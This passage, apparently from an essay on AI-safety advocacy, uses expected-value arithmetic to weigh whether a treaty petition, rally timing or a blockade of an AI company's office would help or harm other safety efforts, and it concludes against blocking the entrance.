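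Timing is sometimes the easiest part of a plan to change. If a moderate bill is two weeks from a vote, a campaign group can hold its march the week after the vote.

Each of these changes can also weaken the campaign. The plan that adds a 1% chance of a treaty averts 0.2 points and does 0.09 points of damage. Suppose a quieter version cuts the chance of harm from 30% to 10% but also reduces the added chance of a treaty to 0.75%. The damage falls to 0.03 points and the gain to 0.15, so the net benefit rises only from 0.11 to 0.12, which is hardly worth the effort. If the added chance of a treaty fell to 0.5% instead, the net benefit would drop to 0.07, and the group would do better to keep the original plan.

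### A treaty petition and a blocked doorway

Suppose a group wants to hold a peaceful rally and present a petition for a treaty, and a critic objects that this will hurt a charity working on incident reporting. The critic's concern is that a few White House officials will think less of the charity because the same foundation funds both groups. That is specific enough to take seriously, but the critic still has to show that the officials hadn't already dismissed everyone the foundation funds. If they hadn't, the petitioners can find another donor. On these facts, the critic has a good argument about the funding but a poor one against the petition.

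The answer could be different if a committee chair had said that holding the rally that month would make her abandon an incident-reporting bill. It would then be clear whom the rally would alienate, how that would damage other safety work, and by how much, but postponing the rally would still be enough to prevent the damage. Dropping the petition would make sense only if she objected to it at any time, her bill was worth more than the petition's small chance of success, and changing the speaker or sponsor would not remove her objection.

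Now suppose the same group plans to block the entrance to an AI company's office. It could make its demand at a peaceful rally instead, so p should include only the chance of success that the blockade adds over a rally. Suppose this is 0.1%, worth 0.02 points, and the blockade raises the chance of harm to other efforts from 30% to 50%. The extra damage is 0.2 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.06 points, three times the gain. The group should cancel the blockade but keep calling for the treaty.

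Enough publicity could reverse this. If the blockade added 1% to the treaty's chances, it would avert 0.2 points and pass the test, leaving aside the law and the people it inconvenienced. Disruption might also make moderates look better to the public, as in some of the flank experiments, but the people stuck outside this office include staff who help decide whether outside safety researchers may test the company's models. The blockade would do its damage unusually directly, and the group would have to change little to avoid it, since the protesters can stand beside the door instead of blocking it.
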